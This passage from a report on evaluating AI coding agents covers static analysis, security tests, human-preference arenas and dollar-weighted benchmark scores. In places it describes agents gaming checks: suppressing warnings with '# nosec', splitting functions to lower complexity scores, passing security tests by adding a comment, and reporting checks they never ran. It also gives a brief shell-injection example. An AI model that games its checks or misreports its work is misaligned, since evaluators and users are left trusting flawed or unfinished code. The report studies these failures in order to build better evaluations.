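The last line passes the text to a command shell, where a semicolon starts a new command. A user who entered `may.tar; rm notes.txt` could make the server delete a file.

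Bandit, a security checker for Python, looks for risky constructions such as `shell=True`. CodeQL and Semgrep can also follow data through the program. They start where the untrusted name enters, trace it through assignments and function calls, and warn if it reaches the shell without a suitable check. This avoids some false alarms about commands that no user can influence. But they recognize only the inputs, checks and dangerous operations that their rules describe.

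### Agents that extend their own code

A single small patch may not show whether an agent writes maintainable code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore has agents build a program and then extend it several times. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the previous conversation.

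In one problem, the agent must build a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters rules for Python throughout its first version will have to rewrite much of it later.

Orlanski and colleagues measure how much of a program's complexity sits in its most complex functions:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

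erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

`check_expense` has nine lines and a complexity of 6, so its mass is 6 × √9 = 18. If the program's only other function had 36 lines and a complexity of 12, its mass would be 12 × √36 = 72, and erosion would be 72/(18 + 72), or 0.8.

Their second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 rules for wasteful code. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240. The function handled seven command-line options with nearly identical pairs of branches instead of calling one shared helper.

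The agents' programs averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for current versions of 473 open-source Python repositories. The agents wrote new programs to fixed specifications, so they weren't doing the same work as the people who wrote the repositories. The researchers also based some of the 137 rules on wasteful code they had seen from agents, so agents' code is more likely to match them. The rise in erosion during a run is better evidence, because it compares each agent's code with an earlier version of the same code. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human repositories, but usually by less.

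*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents an old version of a real Python project and the tests from a version that is on average 233 days newer. One agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another changes the code to meet them. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds. The original set had 100 tasks, and the published release has 226, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

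The score after each round is the fraction of the difference in passing tests between the two versions that the agents have made up. If the old version passes 100 tests and the newer one passes 150, code that passes 130 scores (130 − 100)/(150 − 100) = 0.6. The final score averages all the rounds and can give later ones more weight, since poor early decisions should make later work harder. But a more capable model will also score higher for reasons unrelated to maintainability.

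On the tasks the agents solved, the static measures contradicted each other. Code from 15 of the 20 models did better than the human code on Pylint's score, but code from all 20 did worse on the Maintainability Index. An evaluator who used only one of these measures could rate the same code as better or worse than the human code, depending on the measure.

### Do the measures predict later trouble?

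Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested this more directly:

1. They took tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and emptied some of the functions in each project's starting code.
2. An agent rewrote these functions. The researchers kept its version only if it passed every pass-to-pass test and still failed every fail-to-pass test, so it worked like the human code without already solving the task.
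3. The same model then attempted the original task twice, once with the human code and once with the agent's.

Success was lower with the agent's code in 12 of the 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. The smallest benchmark had only 16 tasks in this comparison, so one task could change its result by more than six points.

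Patel and colleagues then examined 405 pairs of attempts in which only one attempt succeeded. Differences in the rewritten functions' complexity, length or number of operators did not predict which attempt failed. The estimates were imprecise, however, so a moderate effect is still possible.

Changes to input checks or error handling were more informative. If the agent's rewrite changed either of these, the odds that only the attempt with the human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). For example, the rewrite might return an empty value where the original code raised an error, a difference that complexity measures don't capture.

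Some of these failures may come from tests that require the human project's exact errors. The study also covers only one follow-up change, and complexity may matter more after 20. Still, it suggests that a grader shouldn't assume code with a lower complexity score will be easier for the next agent to extend.

Static warnings also seem to be poor predictors of which patches maintainers merge. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 73.5% of the agent pull requests it examined. Many of the merged pull requests added Pylint warnings, often while removing others. Some added Bandit warnings, and maintainers merged them without visible discussion of security.

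Whether a pull request was merged is an unreliable measure of its quality. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that characteristics of the submitter were the strongest predictors of merging, for both people and agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which most rejected agent pull requests were duplicates, failed their builds or tests, or lost their reviewers' attention. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) concludes from a reading of 717 agent pull requests that the outcome alone can't measure an agent's performance.

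A fairer test would compare static analysis warnings with the reasons reviewers give for rejecting patches. METR's maintainers recorded which patches they rejected for poor code quality, so someone could run static analysis on those patches and on the accepted ones.

### Security tests and security warnings

A warning marks code that resembles a known kind of flaw. A security test attacks the running program and checks whether the attack works.

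Suppose the expense tracker displays any expense whose number appears in the web address, without checking who owns it. The code is an ordinary database query, and a static analyser would need the application's access rules to find the fault. A security test can confirm the flaw by signing in as one user, requesting another user's expense, and checking whether the page shows it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built 186 tasks around such tests. Their benchmark, SusVibes, starts from commits in which developers fixed a security flaw in a Python project. The researchers go back to the version before the fix, remove the whole feature, and ask an agent to write it without mentioning security. They check the tests on three versions of the project:

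| Version | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature removed | Fail | Fail |
| Feature with the flaw | Pass | Fail |
| Feature with the flaw fixed | Pass | Pass |

SWE-agent, an agent program running Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 11.8%. In a Django task, its code returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The login page then responded faster for some existing accounts than for nonexistent ones, so an attacker could discover usernames by comparing response times. The function still gave the right answer, so it would pass functional tests.

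Security tests, like other tests from an original fix, can be too strict. Zhao and colleagues therefore reviewed every security test by hand and revised those that depended on one implementation.

They can also be too weak. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) took many of its 150 scenarios from an existing collection and found that many of the collection's tests inspected the source text instead of the program's behaviour, so an agent could sometimes pass by adding a particular comment. Security experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program, then checked them on vulnerable code with the lines of the correct fix pasted in as comments. Any test suite that accepted this code needed more work.

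A third benchmark, *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), combines attacks with static analysis. It starts agents at the point where a developer introduced a memory error into a C or C++ project. It labels an agent's patch vulnerable if a program that triggers the historical flaw succeeds against it, and suspicious if that program fails but Semgrep gives a new warning.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Highest share that worked | Highest share that worked and was secure |
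|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | 186 | 57.0% | 12.9% |
| SecureVibeBench | 105 | 48.6% | 23.8% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | 450 | 91.3% | 25.1% |

The two figures in each row may come from different agents. The last benchmark tested much newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gap between working and secure code is not limited to older agents. These percentages don't estimate how often agents write insecure code in general, because every task involves a feature where people had already made a security mistake.

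A grader should count a security pass only if the functional tests pass too, since a feature that doesn't work may leave nothing to attack. Even then, a pass shows only that the code resists the attacks in the tests. Static analysis can point to other flaws, which is why SecureVibeBench uses it alongside security tests.

### How many warnings are false alarms?

Sajadi and colleagues ran CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit on patches for SWE-bench issues. They kept a finding only if at least two tools had reported new problems in the same file, and one of the researchers then examined what remained:

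| Source of the patches | Issues | New findings | After requiring two tools | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 1,440 | 185 | 135 |
| Developers | 21,294 | 1,398 | 17 | 12 |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 1,057 | 54 | 4 |

Llama's patches had 11 times as many confirmed flaws as the developers' patches, although the raw counts were similar. The published counts for the separate tools don't add up to the totals in the table, but even their sums, 1,768 for Llama and 1,105 for the developers, differ by a factor of only 1.6.

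Requiring two tools to agree can also exclude real flaws that only one of them can detect, so the confirmed counts may be incomplete.

For OpenHands, another agent program, 122 of the 195 findings that met the two-tool rule were in tests, scripts for reproducing bugs, packages or tools that the agent had left in the repository. A reviewer might object to those files, but the findings in them are not security flaws in the project's own code.

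SecureVibeBench examined 120 pieces of code that Semgrep had flagged as suspicious and judged 11.4% vulnerable, 39.0% risky under certain conditions and 49.6% harmless. Rejecting every suspicious patch would therefore discard many harmless ones. Suspicious patches made up 4.9% of all solutions, and the two better agent programs produced functionally correct code in slightly under 40% of cases. If that rate held across all solutions, about one correct solution in eight was suspicious, and rejecting them all would discard about 6% of correct solutions because of false alarms.

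The rate of suspicious patches also depends on what they are compared with. The 4.9% figure is based on warnings that weren't there before the agent's patch. When the researchers compared the agents' patches with the original developers' changes instead, 2.6% were suspicious. The first comparison measures the risk added to the project, and the second measures how the agent did relative to a person.

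### Lowering the count without improving the code

An agent can remove a warning without removing its cause. In Python, the comment `# nosec` makes Bandit skip a line, and a change to a tool's settings can switch off a rule everywhere. A grader can prevent both by using the original project's settings and ignoring suppression comments that the patch added.

Complexity scores are harder to protect. In the erosion example, an agent could split the function with a complexity of 12 arbitrarily into two functions with complexities of 6 and 7. Erosion would fall from 0.8 to 0, because neither function exceeds the limit of 10. A developer would still have to understand the same decisions, now spread over two functions.

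Better scores also don't mean that the program works better. Orlanski and colleagues gave three models a prompt that listed kinds of bloated code to avoid:

| Model | Prompt | Stages that passed every test | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Basic | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Avoid bloated code | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | Basic | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
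| GPT-5.4 | Avoid bloated code | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | Basic | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | Avoid bloated code | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Erosion and verbosity fell for every model, but no model passed more stages, and GPT-5.5 dropped from 29 to 18. The results for the basic prompt come from each model's best run, which may exaggerate the drop. The code may also have become easier to read, which the tests don't measure. But an evaluator who looked only at the static scores would have reported a large improvement and missed the lost functionality.

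### When a warning should block a patch

A security warning should block a patch once a test or a person has confirmed that an attacker can exploit the flaw. If the code handles passwords, payments or untrusted input, the grader can hold the patch until someone has checked the warning. For other code, the grader can send an unconfirmed warning to the reviewer with the line that caused it.

Some rules need no such confirmation. A patch that Python can't parse won't run, and a project may already reject changes that fail its own lint checks. Blocking these patches holds them to a standard that human contributors also have to meet.

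Before letting any other rule block changes, an evaluator can run it on changes the project has already merged. Suppose it would have blocked 10 of the last 100, and the maintainers consider only one of those warnings justified. The rule would have blocked nine acceptable changes to catch one bad one, so it should only produce warnings.

Complexity, duplication and the Maintainability Index should usually inform the reviewer's judgment as well. A sudden rise in complexity, for example, can help a reviewer find a function that has grown from 40 lines to 240, but the reviewer still has to decide whether it needs restructuring. When comparing agents, the evaluator should use the same tools and rules throughout and check a sample of each agent's warnings by hand, since the share of false alarms can differ greatly between agents.

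## Ranking coding assistants by pairwise human preference

Tests, rubrics and static analysers all apply criteria that somebody fixed in advance. An arena is a service that instead shows people two results for the same request and ranks the systems by which results people choose. A typical comparison has five steps:

1. A person enters a request of their own.
2. The arena's software picks two systems and sends the request to both, hiding their names.
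3. The person examines or tries out both results and votes for the better one. Many arenas also accept a tie or a vote that both are bad.
4. The software stores the vote and reveals the names.
5. After many votes, a statistical model gives each system a rating.

The best-known service of this kind compares chat answers. *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, reports more than 1.5 million votes, about 280,000 of them on coding. Later arenas kept the procedure but showed people code completions, running programs or repository changes instead of a chat window.

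### From votes to a rating

The share of votes that a system wins isn't a fair score, because a system that mostly met weak opponents would win more often. Arenas therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system i a strength b_i and predicts:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(b_j - b_i))

Two systems of equal strength each win half the votes between them. An analyst uses logistic regression to find the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between strengths affect how probable the votes are, so the analyst can set one system's strength to any value.

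Most arenas publish the strengths on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. One unit of b equals 400/ln(10), or about 174 points, so a 100-point lead is a difference of 0.576 in b:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(-0.576)) = 0.64

A system with a 100-point rating lead wins about 64% of the votes against its opponent. In June 2026, Arena (2026), formerly LMArena, rated Claude Fable 5 at 1,654 for web development and GLM-5.2 at 1,593. With that 61-point lead, Fable is expected to win 59% of their comparisons.

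Small leads are often within the margin of error. In the January edition of LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026), the second-ranked model had 1,481 points (±17) and the third had 1,479 (±10). The leaderboard listed the second-ranked model's possible rank as second to fifth.

Analysts usually calculate such intervals by resampling the recorded votes and refitting the model about 100 times. If they draw votes one at a time, they treat each vote as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger than the intervals show when a few enthusiasts cast many of the votes.

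The model also puts every system on a single scale. If A wins 64% of votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, then A should win 76% against C. This prediction can fail if C is especially good at something A does badly, such as games. The ratings then depend on how many people asked for games.

### Completions inside an editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from programmers during their ordinary work. Its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code shows two completions, one above the other. Tab inserts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one, and either counts as a vote. A programmer who wants neither continues typing.

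In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on 10 models, about one vote for every 390 suggestions. The extension placed the two completions in random order and waited for both before showing either, so a fast model gained no advantage within a pair. Since people voted less often when they had to wait, the researchers favoured quicker pairs of models, which cut the median delay from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

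Users chose the top completion 86% of the time. They took a median of six seconds to choose it and nine to choose the bottom one, so most weren't pressing Tab automatically. Some may have read the top completion and accepted it because it was good enough.

Random order prevents the habit of picking the top completion from favouring any one model, but the habit still makes the models look more alike than they are. Suppose 72% of votes go to the top completion regardless of its content, and the other 28% follow a real comparison. The top completion wins half of those comparisons, so it gets 72% + 14% = 86% of all votes, as in the study. If model A wins 64% of the real comparisons, it wins only 0.72 × 50% + 0.28 × 64% = 54% of all votes, and its lead shrinks from 100 Elo points to 27.

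An analyst can recover part of the difference by adding a term c for the advantage of being on top:

P(top beats bottom) = 1 / (1 + exp(b_bottom - b_top - c))

In this example, the extra term would raise A's estimated lead from 27 points to 58. Chi and colleagues' main regression has no such term, so their ratings probably understate how strongly attentive users preferred the better models.

The results depended more on the kind of task than on the programming language. Win rates on algorithm problems differed from those on front-end and back-end code by more than 16.6 percentage points for 14 of the 45 pairs of models. Win rates on Python differed that much from those on other languages for only 3 pairs. However, algorithm problems made up 18% of the data, or about 46 votes per pair on average, so chance may explain some of the 14 large differences.

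A related ranking comes closer to grading patches. The user highlights some code, describes a change, and chooses between two diffs. Arena reports about 3,000 votes on six models for these edits. The user has already located the code, whereas in a repository task the agent may have to find the right files first.

### Programs and web pages that voters can try

People often misjudge code they read but don't run. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models asked for a photo gallery. Both models' code looked reasonable, but only one produced a working grid of pictures when it ran.

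BigCodeArena runs both programs and lets users click through them and edit the code. In five months it recorded 14,123 conversations with 10 models, from more than 500 internet addresses. The researchers also recruited 15 volunteer experts and kept the 4,731 votes from conversations in which the user had sent at least two requests and the code had run.

The site shows the results only after both programs have finished running. Zhuo and colleagues also recalculated the ratings using only pairs written in the same language, and then only pairs that ran in the same environment. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini led every time, so differences in language or environment don't explain their lead.

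On WebDev Arena, which opened in December 2024, models build complete web applications. Arena found that many of the votes came from sample requests on the site's main page. Removing repeated requests reduced the number of votes from 103,096 to 61,473 but barely changed the ranking.

The way Arena collected the code had a larger effect. It originally required models to return code in a fixed data format. Without this requirement, the tested models gained between 13 and 89 points. With an 89-point gain, a model free of the requirement would win about 62% of votes against the same model under it. A rating therefore describes a model together with the operator's set-up, and changing the set-up can affect the rating more than switching to a slightly better model.

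The site also accepted only single-file applications written with the web framework React. In *WebDev Arena*, a blog post about the launch, Willison called it a "React, TypeScript and Tailwind benchmark", after the tools it required. Good results there don't show that a model can navigate a large repository.

Its successor, Code Arena, opened in November 2025, as InfoQ (2025) reported. Models now work as agents that create and edit several files. Arena says voters assess whether the application works, how easy it is to use, and how closely it follows the request. Voters also judge its appearance. Arena started a new leaderboard instead of merging in the old votes because the two systems collected votes under different conditions. By June 2026, the new leaderboard had 391,241 votes on 90 models.

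### Agents that change a repository

Windsurf, a code editor from Cognition, has an Arena Mode in which two agents with hidden names work side by side on the same request. According to Briefly's *Windsurf Introduces Arena Mode to Compare AI Models During Development*, both can access the developer's own codebase and tools. The developer picks one result, and the next request builds on it, so a bad choice sets back the developer's own work, which a bad vote on a public demonstration site doesn't do.

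Unlike Copilot Arena, Windsurf doesn't hold back the faster result, so a developer can vote for the agent that finishes first if its work is good enough. In *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard*, Cognition defends this as a way to measure the trade-off between speed and quality.

This rule may explain some surprising positions. In Cognition's *Arena Leaderboard*, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 has 1,015 points (±30) and GPT-5.3-Codex has 959 (±27), which implies that Haiku wins 58% of their comparisons. Haiku's patches might be better, or developers might prefer to wait less. Cognition didn't publish breakdowns by task or user when it explained the rule, so outsiders can't separate the two explanations. This ranking is of little use to someone who runs agents overnight, because the voters were waiting at their screens.

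SWE-Agent-Arena's *A4SE Leaderboard* covers agents that developers run from a command line. Two anonymous agents attempt the same software task in identical isolated environments, and the public votes on the results.

In June 2026 Arena introduced a ranking called Agent Arena that has no paired votes at all. A session with an agent can last for hundreds of turns, and few people would follow two such sessions at once. Each user therefore works with one randomly assigned model. Arena originally calculated the ranking from five signals:

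- whether the user approves or disapproves of the finished task
- whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints
- whether the agent's response to a correction satisfies the user
- how many commands the agent needs to recover from a failed one
- whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist

A model's score on each signal is its difference from an average model. If users approve 62% of one model's tasks and 55% of an average model's, the first model scores +7 points. Random assignment prevents a model from doing well just because it attracts easier requests.

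The overall score is the unweighted mean of the five differences. A five-point drop in an agent's rate of calls to nonexistent tools therefore raises its score as much as a five-point rise in the share of its tasks that users approve, although most users would care far more about approval. On 18 November 2026, Arena announced updated signals and a new Agent Arena Index.

Since August 2026, users have also been able to connect a GitHub repository. According to Arena, the agent edits a copy, shows the diff and opens a pull request. But Agent Arena doesn't mainly rank repository work. In one week of 160,480 tasks, 17.5% involved writing code and 8.9% involved debugging. The rest included research, planning and documents.

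### What sways a vote and what voters miss

Suppose voters compare two of the expense tracker's patches. One shows a message but still saves the blank expense, and the other disables the Save button. A voter who leaves the amount empty will see a helpful message in the first and an unresponsive button in the second, and may well choose the first even though it doesn't work.

Voters also have little time to find such faults. The median vote in Copilot Arena came seven seconds after the completions appeared. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which released 6,858 comparisons from Code Arena, kept only votes from people who had spent between one and ten minutes on the two websites. In that time, a voter can notice a broken menu but could easily miss a leak of one user's data to another.

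Agents can make this worse by describing their work inaccurately. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions in October 2026 and found that even leading ones sometimes reported checks they hadn't performed. A user who trusts such a report may approve an unfinished task.

Operators can control some influences on the vote better than others:

| Influence | Control | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
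| Position on the screen | Random order, or a term for position in the statistical model | Votes cast without comparing say little about quality |
| Speed | Show both results at once | The rating ignores a delay that users would notice in real work |
| A developer's reputation | Hide the names until after the vote | Regular voters may recognise a model's style |
| Repeated sample requests | Count each request once | Volunteers still choose the other requests |
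| Length | Add the difference in length to the statistical model | A longer result may really be more complete |

Appearance is harder to control for because it is often part of what the user asked for. *The Future of Live Coding Evaluations*, a blog post by anaygupta2004, argues that Code Arena largely measures a model's taste in web design. That may be the right measure for a company that builds landing pages, but it is of little use to a team that maintains a payroll system.

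The requests have a similar bias. In WebDev Arena, the three largest categories of request were website design (15.3%), games (12.1%) and copies of existing products (11.6%). People who try an arena for fun can ask for a chess game, but few will upload their employer's code. More votes from the same kind of volunteer would narrow the confidence intervals without correcting this bias.

### Do votes agree with tests and experts?

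Chi and colleagues compared their ranking with three test-based benchmarks and found Spearman correlations of only -0.15 to 0.10. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's coding votes was 0.62. They conclude that votes measure something the benchmarks don't.

Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they compared at most ten models. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value from about -0.6 to 0.7, and an observed correlation of 0.62 with a true value from about 0 to 0.9. The benchmarks also consisted of self-contained problems, such as programming-contest questions, so the comparison doesn't show how votes relate to tests on repository tasks. *Computer Agent Arena*, with 2,201 votes on 12 agents that operate a desktop computer, also reports that existing benchmarks diverge from users' judgments.

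Language models predict individual votes only moderately well. Zhuo and colleagues asked 15 models whether the user had preferred one answer, the other or neither. The best was right 58.7% of the time when it saw only the conversation and code, and 66.2% when it also saw screenshots or other output. Most models improved with the output, but one model's accuracy fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

Some of the errors come from the judges, which are now old models. Others may reflect disagreement between people, since a second voter might have chosen differently. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people agreed much more about patches when they shared a rubric, which arena voters don't have. *WebDevJudge* addresses this by pairing human preferences between web applications with a structured rubric for each request.

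Since July 2026, Arena has also published ratings from reward models, which learn from past votes to predict new ones. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, they draw on millions of users' preferences. These models can provide a rating before people have voted, but they may not learn to penalise faults that voters rarely notice, such as a blank expense in the database.

None of these studies asked maintainers to review the results that voters preferred. But METR's maintainers rejected some working patches solely because the code was poor, a problem voters wouldn't see by looking at a running application.

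### Tuning a model to win votes

Once a ranking becomes important, developers have a reason to optimise for votes. In April 2025, Meta entered Chatbot Arena with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised for human preference. The version people could download was a different model, so the rating didn't apply to it.

LMArena replied that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", in a statement Willison reproduces. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public version of Meta's model to the arena and changed its rules. The new rules deal with undisclosed variants, but a developer can still tune the model it releases.

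*Arena incentives degrade ecological validity*, by the investment research firm Sacra, argues that Arena's published votes help developers learn what wins. In a separate profile, Sacra describes how AI companies pay to test unreleased models with Arena's users, so Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. These customers can test several candidates and release the one that voters like best, though the arrangement doesn't show that Arena favours them.

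Arena has responded to doubts about its methods by publishing its ranking code, so outsiders can check how votes become ratings. It also says it measures and corrects for the effect of each website change on voting. Neither step prevents developers from optimising for appearance. A more direct remedy is to combine votes with another check, as Arena did in July 2026 with a leaderboard for text and search that also takes factual accuracy into account. A coding arena could combine votes with hidden tests.

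### Choosing an assistant for a team

An arena is useful when the answer depends on what people prefer. No fixed test can determine which of two working dashboards is clearer, or whether a better patch is worth an extra ten-minute wait. Voters can also give credit to a completion that is slightly wrong but saves a programmer time, while a test would fail it.

The resulting rating doesn't show whether any particular patch is correct. It averages votes on other patches, usually for other requests, and even a vote on the patch itself shows only that one person preferred it to one alternative. In WebDev Arena, voters marked both applications as bad in 18% of comparisons. BigCodeArena treats such a vote as a tie, so two agents that fail every task would get equal ratings, just like two agents that solve every task.

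A team can run a small arena on its own work and avoid some of these problems:

1. It selects recent requests and has both agents attempt each one in a fresh copy of the repository.
2. It runs the available tests and reports those results separately. Only pairs in which both patches pass go to the voters.
3. It shows the diffs and the running applications together, in random order and without names.
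4. Voters choose a patch, or reject both, and give a reason.
5. The organiser shows some pairs again in the opposite order, and adds some in which one patch has a known hidden defect.

If one agent wins 60 of 100 votes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%, so a team needs more than 100 votes to detect a modest preference. Repeating some pairs shows how consistent the voters are. The team can also add pairs in which one patch has a known defect. If voters choose the defective patch about half the time, their votes don't help detect that kind of defect, and the team needs a test or a code review to find it.

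## Weighting scores by what a task paid

In an arena, a vote on a one-line fix counts as much as a vote on a large feature, and most test-based benchmarks also give every task the same weight. A payout-weighted score instead counts each task by the money that somebody once paid for it. It still needs another grader, such as a set of browser tests, to decide whether each patch passes:

dollars earned = sum(v × s)

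share of the money earned = sum(v × s) / sum(v)

In these formulas, v is a task's price, and s is 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose an agent attempts tasks priced at $50, $250 and $1,000 and solves the first two. It solves 67% of the tasks but earns only $300 of the $1,300 available, or 23%.

Weighting scores by payment can't correct the grader's mistakes, and it makes mistakes on high-paying tasks count for more. If the agent's patch for the $1,000 task was correct and a faulty test rejected it, that mistake cost the agent 77% of the money.

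### SWE-Lancer's dollar scores

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark that grades changes to the Expensify app with browser tests, reports a score weighted by what each task paid. According to Miserendino and colleagues, prices range from $50 for a bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature and average about $700. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of AI agents and their benchmarks, gives the early result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the managerial ones and earned about $403,000 of the $1 million available.

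That total combines two very different kinds of work, since in the managerial tasks the model only chooses between proposals. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, from April 2025, describes a payout as the money paid to the freelancer who completed the task. If the managerial tasks use the same payouts, a model that picks the right proposal is credited with what the freelancer was paid to carry it out.

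The system card reports earnings on coding and managerial tasks separately for SWE-Lancer Diamond, the benchmark's $500,800 public part. o4-mini earned $56,375 on coding tasks but at most $14,250 on managerial ones, often because it misidentified the cause of the bug. Its predecessor o1 earned $137,125 on the managerial tasks. o4-mini's weakness on these tasks would not be visible in a combined total.

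In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* gave new totals for the Diamond coding tasks: $112,000 for GPT-5, $86,000 for o3, $66,000 for o4-mini and $34,000 for GPT-4.1. o4-mini's total is almost $10,000 higher than in April. The increase doesn't show that the model improved, because OpenAI revised the dataset in July and, according to the system card, results may vary significantly between runs.

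The August announcement doesn't state the maximum, and $500,800 would be the wrong one to use because it includes the managerial tasks. Without the right maximum, it is easy to convert a dollar figure to the wrong percentage. LLM Stats' *SWE-Lancer (IC-Diamond subset)* leaderboard, which collects published scores, lists GPT-5 first with 100%, perhaps because somebody made this mistake.

GPT-5.3-Codex is second with 81.4%. That figure does come from OpenAI, but *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) gives no dollar total and doesn't specify whether 81.4% is a share of the tasks or of the money. The two shares can differ widely when a few tasks pay far more than the rest.

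### The effective number of tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 99 tasks that paid $250 each and one that paid $32,000. The total is $56,750, so an agent that solves only the $32,000 task scores 56%, while an agent that solves the other 99 scores 44%.

The effective number of tasks measures how much information remains after weighting:

effective number = (sum v)² / sum(v²)

For this benchmark, the effective sample size is 56,750² / (99 × 250² + 32,000²), or about 3.1. The hundred tasks therefore carry about as much information as three equally weighted ones.

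The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If every task has the same independent chance p of passing, the standard error of the share earned is √(p(1 − p) / effective number). When p is 50%, the standard error is 28 percentage points, compared with 5 points for the unweighted share of tasks solved.

An evaluator who knows only the mean price and the standard deviation can use an equivalent formula, in which n is the number of tasks:

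effective number = n / (1 + (standard deviation / mean)²)

*GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of office work from 44 occupations, publishes these statistics. It normally reports how often experts prefer the model's work to a person's, but the statistics show what would happen if it weighted its tasks by their dollar values:

| Set | Tasks | Mean value | Standard deviation | Most valuable task | Effective number |
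|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 220 | $398 | $599 | $4,114 | 67 |
| Full | 1,320 | $391 | $1,297 | $32,029 | 110 |

The full set has six times as many tasks, but its effective number is only 1.6 times as high.

One remedy is to cap the weights. If no task in the first example could count for more than $1,000, the effective number would rise from 3.1 to 92. The score would then no longer be an amount that anybody paid, so the evaluator should publish it under another name.

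### Later benchmarks built on paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects, mostly from Upwork, in fields including 3D design, video, architecture and data analysis. Their mean price is $633 and their median price is $200. The researchers left out back-end programming because their evaluators couldn't easily judge it in a web viewer. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well agents write patches, but they show how dollar scores behave.

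Three people grade the agent's work without tests by comparing it with what the freelancer delivered, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it. Each evaluation takes 11.4 minutes on average. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because the agents failed nearly every project.

The first results show how the count and the money can rank agents differently:

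| Agent | Projects completed | Dollars earned, out of $143,991 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
| GPT-5, using a command line | 1.7% | $1,180 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 |
| GPT-5, using a desktop | 0.8% | $858 |

These percentages correspond to two to six completed projects. Grok 4 completed five but earned less than GPT-5 on the command line, which completed four. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money, because the six it completed paid less than average. With so few successes, the ranking by dollars is mostly luck. Some projects cost over $10,000, and completing one of them would have earned an agent more than five times as much as Manus earned.

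The benchmark's later results use the share of projects as the main score. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the top score in July 2026 as 16.1%. The two top scores may refer to different sets of projects, since 38 of all 240 projects is 15.8% and 37 of the 230 private ones is 16.1%.

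Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, lists dollars earned as one of its four metrics but ranks agents by the share of projects they succeed on. It gives no confidence interval for that share. For 38 successes in 240 projects, the 95% interval is about 12% to 21%.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with a language-model judge. It set the judge's threshold so that the judge and the human evaluators accepted about the same number of projects by older models. On newer models, the judge accepted far more projects than people did: 17.9% against 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% against 8.3% for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but a dollar total based on its verdicts could have been two or three times too high. A benchmark that publishes absolute earnings therefore needs a more accurate grader than a benchmark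 that only ranks models.

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) presents a benchmark of office tasks that gives partial credit and uses an estimated price for each task. It publishes an unweighted score, one weighted by the hours a person needed, and one weighted by price. When scores are weighted by price, an agent that completes half of a $1,000 task is credited with $500. A client might pay nothing for half a spreadsheet, so the price-weighted total is even further from real earnings than a sum over completed tasks.

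### Does the price measure difficulty or value?

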